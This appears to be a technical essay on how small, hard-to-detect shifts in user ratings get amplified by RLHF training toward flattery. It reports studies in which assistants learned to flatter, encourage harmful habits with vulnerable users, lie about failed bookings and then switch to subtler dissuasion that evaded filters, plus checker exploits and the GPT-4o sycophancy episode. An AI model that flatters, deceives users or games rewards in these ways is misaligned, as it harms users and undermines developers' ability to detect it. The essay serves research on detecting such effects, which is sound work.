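An assistant can change its average rating without changing anyone's opinion if it affects who leaves a rating. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied, and 1% of users in each group leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In 10,000 conversations, the assistant gets 60 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down. Then it starts to praise users, which doesn't change how satisfied they are but makes satisfied users 20% more likely to leave a rating. The count becomes 72 to 40, and the thumbs-up rate rises from 60% to 64%.

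With a billion conversations, the analyst would get the same 64%, only more precisely. Similarly, rain may affect both hotel guests' opinions and whether they write a review. Randomly choosing which users receive praise wouldn't solve this problem, because the praise would still affect who rates afterward. A better approach is to ask a random sample of users in each group for a rating and persuade nearly all of them to answer.

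The behavior under test may also come with better answers. An update that makes an assistant more flattering might also make it more accurate, and ratings before and after the update would reflect both changes. Preference datasets raise the same problem, since raters may have chosen agreeable responses for their accuracy.

In the emoji study, the confounding factor was length. The average number of emojis a model used explained 79% of the variation between the models' average scores. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared models only on sentences where the models had used the same number of emojis, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the original, and the model in sixth place moved to first. More of the original ratings would only have made the analyst more certain of a ranking that mostly reflected length.

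### How filtering can hide a shift

Developers often remove raters who disagree with others or with themselves, but a rater whose mood or beliefs have changed may do both. For example, the quality checks for *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of image ratings, excluded 16 of 145 annotators, partly by looking for unusually large differences between a person's repeated ratings of the same image. Such a check could exclude a careful rater whose mood had changed between ratings.

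Other filters remove disputed items, where a small rating shift is most likely to reverse the label. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a preference dataset that includes images and other media, dropped 15% of samples because annotators couldn't agree on which response was better.

Suppose 100 raters normally choose the more flattering response in 20% of pairs. If an assistant influences ten of them to choose it in 50% of pairs, the overall share rises to 23%. The influenced raters now disagree with the majority much more often than the others do. If the developer removes the ten raters with the highest rates of disagreement, most or all of the shift will disappear.

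Filtering can also exaggerate a shift. If the assistant influenced 90 of 100 raters and those 90 chose the flattering response in 80% of pairs, the overall share would be 74%. The ten uninfluenced raters would look unreliable, and removing them would raise the share to 80%.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods for removing careless or random answers. It found that most people who give such answers statistically resemble good annotators, so attempts to remove them can instead remove people with minority opinions. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that high agreement requires removing dissenting people or labels, which seems too strong, since clearer instructions can also raise agreement. But an analyst looking for a shift should still start with the unfiltered ratings and check how each filter changes the result.

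### Designs for detecting a small shift

The most important improvement is to randomize the assistant's behavior. A developer could have the assistant praise the plans of a randomly chosen group of users while keeping the advice the same. All users would later rate the same unrelated responses. Apart from chance, any difference between the two groups' ratings would be due to the praise.

Randomizing within clusters also helps, because each contractor, country or week then contributes people to both groups. Anything that raises all the ratings in a cluster cancels out of the comparison, but differences in how clusters respond to the praise remain. In the emoji study, every annotator rated every model, so differences in how harshly they rated overall canceled out, but the annotators still disagreed about which model was best.

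The analysis has to account for repeated ratings by the same person. Steen and Markert suggest averaging related ratings until the averages are independent, or using a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much raters differ in harshness and in preferences.

Another way to reduce noise is to compare each user with themselves. Suppose that a single rating has variance σ² and that a user's ratings on two occasions have correlation r. The variance of the difference between them is

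2σ²(1 − r)

For ratings from two different users, it is 2σ². The benefit therefore depends on r, the share of the noise that comes from stable taste when everyone rates the same responses. In the bakery example, r is 0.8. The limited evidence on preferences between AI responses suggested that occasion noise causes 60% to 85% of disagreement, which would put r between 0.15 and 0.40.

Suppose the analyst wants a 90% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. In a between-user design, each person gives one rating, after either praise or a neutral conversation. This requires 2,100 people in each group, or 4,200 in total. In a within-user design, each person gives one rating under each condition. This requires 2,100 × (1 − r) people in total, where r is the correlation between a person's two ratings.

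| Correlation r | Between users | Within users | Between users, adjusted for an earlier rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4,200 | 1,790 | 4,110 |
| 0.40 | 4,200 | 1,260 | 3,530 |
| 0.80 | 4,200 | 420 | 1,510 |

The within-user design requires fewer people partly because each person gives two ratings. It requires 3,580 ratings when r is 0.15, only 15% fewer than the between-user design, and 840 when r is 0.80, which is 80% fewer.

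A within-user comparison also assumes that the effect of one condition wears off before the next. That may be reasonable for a brief good mood, if the order of conditions is random. It is a poor assumption for beliefs, because if the assistant persuades a user that most small businesses succeed, the user can't easily go back to what they believed before.

For beliefs, the analyst could collect a rating from everyone, randomly assign people to a persuasive or neutral conversation, and then collect a second rating. The last column of the table shows how many people this takes if the analyst uses the first rating to predict the second, which multiplies the variance by 1 − r². Subtracting the first rating instead would add more noise than it removed when r is low. With an r of 0.15, it would raise the requirement to about 7,140 people.

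Repeating some items in the neutral group lets an analyst estimate r and see how ratings change without persuasion. Raters may become tired or stricter over time, and an analyst without a neutral group could mistake the resulting change in ratings for an effect of the assistant.

With a fixed budget, it is usually better to recruit more raters than to collect more ratings from each. If the correlation ρ between ratings from the same person is 0.1, 10,000 ratings count as about 920 independent ones when they come from 100 people and about 5,300 when they come from 1,000. Recruiting and training people costs money, so one rating per person is rarely practical.

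Studies give different advice on how many people should judge each item. Steen and Markert found that judging many summaries once each was more informative for comparing systems' average quality than judging fewer summaries several times. Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, but some of their measures test how well a model reproduces the range of opinion on each item, which a single rating can't show. To detect an average shift, an analyst mainly needs many different people in both groups.

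## Whether training picks up shifts that an analyst would miss

Training can respond to a rating shift that is too small for an analyst to detect. An analyst reports an effect only if it is statistically significant, but a training algorithm adjusts the assistant after every batch of ratings, however weak the evidence. Adjustments caused by noise mostly cancel out, while those caused by a consistent effect add up. If a behavior appears in a tenth of conversations and raises the thumbs-up rate by 3 points, its effect clearly exceeds the noise after about 32,400 rated conversations. Noise protects users more when the behavior is very rare or affects only the ratings of later conversations.

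### How a small effect outgrows the noise

Suppose an assistant praises the user in a share q of its conversations, and praise raises the chance of a thumbs-up by δ. (Here δ is the effect of a behavior on the rating, not a preference margin.) A simple training algorithm makes praise more likely when a conversation with praise gets an above-average rating, and less likely when it gets a below-average one. Conversations without praise have the opposite effect. The push that one conversation gives to praise is

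push = (rating − average rating) × (b − q)

where b is 1 if the assistant praised the user and 0 if it didn't. If σ² is the variance of a rating, then

- the average push is δq(1−q), and
- the standard deviation of a push is about σ√(q(1−q)).

After N independent ratings, the consistent part adds up to Nδq(1−q), while the random part has grown only to σ√(Nq(1−q)). The ratio between them is

signal-to-noise ratio = (δ/σ) × √(Nq(1−q))

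An analyst has a 90% chance of detecting an effect when this ratio is 3.24. Setting the ratio to 3.24 and solving for the number of ratings gives

n ≈ 10.5σ²/(δ²q(1−q))

With δ = 0.03, q = 0.1 and σ² = 0.25 (the variance of a thumbs rating when half are positive), n is about 32,400. If users rate 1% of conversations, collecting that many ratings takes about 3.2 million conversations.

Training and testing differ most when there are fewer ratings than this.

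| Rated conversations | Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance that an analyst detects the effect | Chance that training makes praise more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3 | 5% | 62% |
| 3,100 | 1.0 | 17% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 44% | 96% |
| 32,400 | 3.24 | 90% | over 99.9% |

With 3,100 ratings, an analyst would miss the effect about five times out of six, but training would make praise more common about five times out of six.

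The difference is larger when many small effects act at once. If 1,000 separate behaviors each please raters slightly, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5, an analyst who tests them one by one would miss more than 900. Training adjusts all of them together, and if their noise is independent, the combined ratio is 0.5 × √1,000, or about 16. Some of the behaviors would become less common by chance, but the assistant as a whole would almost certainly become more pleasing to raters.

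### Rare behaviors and delayed effects

As q approaches zero, the number of ratings needed grows without limit. The table keeps the effect at 3 points.

| Share of conversations with the behavior | Rated conversations needed | Of these, with the behavior | All conversations, if users rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11,700 | 5,800 | 1.2 million |
| 10% | 32,400 | 3,200 | 3.2 million |
| 1% | 295,000 | 2,900 | 29 million |
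| 0.1% | 2.9 million | 2,900 | 292 million |

Training needs about 2,900 rated examples of a rare behavior, which take longer to collect the rarer the behavior is. If the assistant never shows the behavior, the push from training is zero. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, make the same point about a simulated model: a trait linked to reward can't spread if no response displays it. The push is also zero if the assistant always shows the behavior, because training then has no responses without it for comparison.

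A behavior grows faster once it becomes more common. Under the simple rule above, the average push per conversation is 90 times as large at 10% as at 0.1%. A behavior could therefore stay rare through many updates and then spread quickly.

Long conversations complicate this because one thumbs-up may cover many turns, and a simple algorithm gives every turn the same credit. Suppose a conversation has ten turns and the rating reflects the user's average reaction to them. Praise in one turn then moves the rating by only 0.3 points. The ten turns together provide the same signal as before, but their random pushes make the noise √10 times as large, so training needs ten times as many rated conversations, or 324,000. If praise in any one turn instead raised the whole rating by 3 points, each conversation would offer ten chances to learn, and about 3,200 would be enough. (Both figures assume that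 the assistant's decisions to praise are independent from turn to turn.)

Effects on a later conversation are harder for training to pick up. If an assistant praises a business plan and the user's good mood raises the rating of an unrelated answer an hour later, ordinary training credits the unrelated answer. The praise gets credit only if the developer adds up each user's ratings across conversations, or if the assistant tends to praise the same user in both conversations.

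Carry-over can also influence training when a developer compares whole versions of an assistant. If each user stays with one version for several weeks, that version's average rating reflects any lasting effect it has on users' moods or beliefs. A developer who keeps the higher-rated version would then favor carry-over that raises ratings, without knowing which conversation caused it.

### From a preference shift to the assistant's behavior

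RLHF first fits a reward model to the ratings. Suppose a change in users' mood raises the share who prefer warm responses to plain ones from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting reward difference rises from 0 to log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

A reward model can learn a small rating shift tied to warmth from one label per pair, provided it recognizes warmth across many pairs. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating how raters split on a single pair to within 10 percentage points can take 97 labels. But a reward model can pool what it learns from similar pairs. With 10,000 labels on warm and plain responses, the standard error of the reward difference would be about 0.02, far smaller than a difference of 0.12.

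The reward model then scores the responses that the assistant writes during training, and gives warm ones the same 0.12 advantage each time. Rater disagreement affects the reward model's estimate of that advantage but adds no new noise during this scoring.

Developers usually penalize the assistant for moving too far from the model they started with. Let λ be the strength of that penalty. Lin and colleagues give the formula for direct preference optimization, a method that trains an assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model. It implies

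new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / λ)

The odds are the probability of a warm response divided by the probability of a plain one. The table shows where training would end up if it continued until the reward and the penalty balanced.

| Penalty strength λ | Odds multiplied by | Warm responses, starting from 50% | Warm responses, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% | 11% |
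| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% | 27% |
| 0.02 | about 400 | 99.8% | 98% |

With λ = 1 and a model that starts out evenly split between warm and other responses, the assistant gives warm responses exactly as often as raters prefer them. A smaller λ weakens the penalty, so a 3-point preference becomes a much larger change in behavior. Soubki and colleagues used λ = 0.02 when training a model on math problems, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used 0.1. Their reward scales and training methods differed, so these values only illustrate the range. Developers also often stop training before the reward and penalty balance.

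A weak penalty amplifies random errors too. With only 100 relevant labels, the standard error of the reward difference would be 0.2. At λ = 0.1, an error of that size would multiply or divide the odds of a warm response by about 7.

### Reward models trained on wrong labels

Random label errors shrink a preference without reversing it, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. If a share e of the labels are wrong, the preference's margin over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 20% errors, a 53% preference would appear as 51.8%.

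Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two sizes of reward model on the result. Swapping 16% of labels halved the smaller model's average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses, and swapping 33% did the same for the larger model. Accuracy changed much less. The smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. A developer who monitors only accuracy could therefore miss a considerable loss of signal.

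Wu also tested how well these reward models could choose among 64 responses that another AI model wrote to each of 200 prompts. The reward model trained with half of its labels swapped did no better than random selection, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the scores it gave its chosen responses kept rising as it had more to choose from, which would look like progress to a developer.

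Label errors changed the model's preferences more when they were concentrated on close pairs. After Wu swapped the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the smaller model reversed 40% of its preferences, almost as many as after random swaps of half of all labels (44%). Swapping the labels on the clearest 30% reversed only 23%. A small rating shift also acts mainly on close pairs, but it would reverse only a few of their labels, whereas Wu reversed them all. Lin and colleagues found that dropping pairs with small reward differences improved their reward models. However, this filter, like others, could hide a small shift.

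*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compared random errors with a systematic shift in the labels, using reward models trained on HelpSteer2. The systematic shift made hardly any difference to the average score on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better response. With random errors in 25%, 50% and 75% of labels, the average score was 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72, and it fell to 0.53, close to chance, when all the labels were random.

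This suggests that reward models are robust to raters who use a scale more generously or harshly than intended. The evidence is weaker for a shift toward one kind of response, because a slight new preference for flattery could leave a benchmark score unchanged if most of the test pairs differ in more obvious ways.

### Errors that an assistant can exploit

Most experiments on noisy rewards involve math or programming, where a program or an AI model checks each answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors multiply the learning signal by

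J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, J is 0.7. The signal is 70% as strong as it would be with a perfect checker, so training needs about twice as many examples to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio.

In one experiment in the review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, so J was 0.2. The model's score on a math test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with no rewards flipped. Another model collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, so tolerance for flipped rewards varies a lot.

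Two studies differ on how serious such errors are. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent mistake and found that, in most settings, training with up to 30% wrong labels worked nearly as well as training without errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses at 20% to 30% wrong labels and no safe threshold. These results are compatible, since a loss can be both measurable and small. If training can still succeed with this many errors, ordinary disagreement among raters is unlikely to make it fail completely.

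Errors that a model can trigger are more dangerous. In arithmetic experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its real accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker wrongly accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The harm depended on how much the trick improved the reward and how often the model used it when training began.

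The model didn't exploit a trick that worked only half the time, because the trick's advantage was too small. This supports the idea that weak effects can fail to spread, but only where a model must choose between the trick and something better. An assistant can both praise a user and answer correctly, so praise may spread even if it raises the rating much less than correctness does.

### Weak effects in every conversation

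Soubki and colleagues describe how a behavior spreads with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. For a behavior that anyone can identify from the response itself, the change in its frequency after an update is

change in frequency = covariance(change in a response's probability, presence of the behavior)

The first term in the covariance is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. A behavior therefore becomes more common if it tends to occur in responses that training makes more likely, even if it isn't why those responses were rewarded.

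The researchers tested this on a small language model that answered four-option arithmetic questions. Each question came with a user's hint, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in testing. Models whose hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time hardly followed them. A random guess is right 25% of the time, so following hints during training was better than guessing only for the first group.

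This shows that training can produce sycophancy when agreement isn't part of the reward. But a hint that is right half the time doubles the success rate of a guess, a much larger advantage than the few-point effects considered here.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings. *Physics of RL* similarly finds, in a toy mathematical model, that reward-seeking (reasoning about how to get a high score) can dominate after varied enough training, even if it is rare at first.

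These works aren't about user ratings, but they suggest that a weak effect could matter if it occurs in every kind of conversation. A friendly tone might slightly improve ratings whether the user asks about a spreadsheet or a bereavement. If friendliness is one general habit, a 3-point effect in all conversations reinforces it as much in total as a 30-point effect in a tenth of them. The 30-point effect has a signal-to-noise ratio √10 times as high, so an analyst who knew which conversations to examine would find it more easily, but on average training would respond equally to both.

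For training to pick up a shift in ratings, the shift must also depend on what the assistant does. If good weather puts users in a good mood, their ratings rise whether the assistant is friendly or not. Training subtracts the average rating, which rises too, so friendliness gets no extra credit.

### Training on simulated user feedback

Williams and colleagues studied what happens when an assistant learns directly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. AI models played the users and rated the assistant. In each round, the researchers sampled 160 starting situations per environment, kept the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, a sixteenth of the total, and trained the assistant to imitate the high-rated ones and avoid the low-rated ones.

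Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds. The assistant encouraged users who wanted to continue a harmful habit, agreed with extreme political views, and claimed to have booked tickets when the booking had failed.

One environment tested a form of carry-over, in which a good experience could raise a user's later ratings in the same conversation. Users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling, and the simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience. The researchers added up the ratings across the conversation, so the assistant's earlier advice got some of the credit for the later ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, and users became much more likely to go ahead.

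Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. The conversations had only two steps, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training was too unstable to produce much more harm. The experiment shows that an assistant can learn from a delayed effect within a short conversation, but provides no evidence about effects that last for days.

In another experiment, only 2% of users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful habits, and it learned to do so with these users while behaving appropriately with the rest. It could identify them because their profiles described them as easily influenced or dependent on the chatbot, although the result didn't require such explicit descriptions. The training didn't change the assistant's average scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so an analyst who relied on those scores would have missed the new behavior.

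A batch of 160 would include only about three users from the 2% group. So few examples could be enough because the simulated ratings were much less noisy than real ones. Every conversation received a rating, and one AI model with fixed instructions represented all the users in each group, which left little room for differences in taste. The simulated users also reacted strongly to encouragement.

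We can use the formula to roughly estimate the effect of real noise. Suppose encouragement raises the thumbs-up rate among vulnerable users from 50% to 80%, and the assistant initially encourages a tenth of them. Training would then need about 324 rated conversations with vulnerable users. If they make up 2% of users, it would need 16,200 rated conversations overall, which would take about 1.6 million conversations if users rate 1% of conversations. Real noise would therefore slow learning a great deal but wouldn't prevent it at a large service.

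This calculation assumes that the assistant can tell who is vulnerable. If it can't, its encouragement also affects ratings from the other 98% of users. Even if encouragement lowered their thumbs-up rate by only 1 point, the average effect would be 0.02 × 30 − 0.98 × 1, or about −0.4 points, and training would discourage the behavior.

The researchers also tried to prevent the harm by mixing in ordinary safety data, but this had little effect, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another AI model judged harmful worked better in some environments. In the booking environment, however, the model switched from lying about successful bookings to trying to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

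### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented real case is the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Thumbs ratings were one of several causes. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse. The company hasn't published how many thumbs ratings it used or how much weight they had, so outsiders can't estimate their share of the effect.

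Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the positive results.

The trial treated user approval as a sign of success, so a model that won approval through flattery would appear to be an improvement. Adding more users to increase statistical power would not have fixed this. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company as saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

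A shortage of ratings was also unlikely to protect users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week and rated 1% of them, the service would collect 32,400 ratings in about an hour.

The episode is evidence that training can amplify what users immediately like. Users may have approved of the flattery because it improved their mood or because it confirmed their beliefs, and OpenAI's account doesn't distinguish between these reasons. The account also gives no evidence that flattery raised the ratings of later, unrelated responses.

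### When noise protects users and when small effects add up

Noise protects users most when a developer has few ratings or the assistant rarely shows the behavior. It also makes a change of opinion less likely to alter a choice, as in the bakery example. Other parts of training can also protect users, such as a reward for accuracy that outweighs the effect of praise, or a strong penalty for moving away from the original model.

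Having few ratings makes the result of training unpredictable, but it doesn't remove the push toward praise. With 300 ratings and a 3-point effect, praise would become less common 38% of the time. In some other cases, a chance run of good ratings would increase praise by much more than its true effect justifies.

Small effects add up when a developer keeps training the same assistant on new ratings. Ten rounds of 3,240 ratings each have about as much total effect as one round of 32,400, because the assistant retains what it learned in earlier rounds. An analyst who tested each round separately would miss the effect in about five rounds out of six, but could find it by combining the rounds.

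The effect on ratings must also keep the same direction as the behavior becomes more common. Users may enjoy occasional praise but find it insincere in every reply. As praise spread, its effect on ratings would then shrink or become negative, and training would stop increasing the amount of praise. A mood effect might fade this way, while a preference for agreement might last longer if users bring new opinions to each conversation.

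A developer can check the effect of training without first finding the shift in the ratings. It could train several copies of an assistant with the user ratings and several without them, then compare how often each group praises users in response to the same prompts. Detecting an increase from 10% to 11% would take about 20,000 responses from each group, plus enough copies to rule out chance differences between training runs. The comparison would need no new user ratings, but the developer would have to know which behavior to measure.
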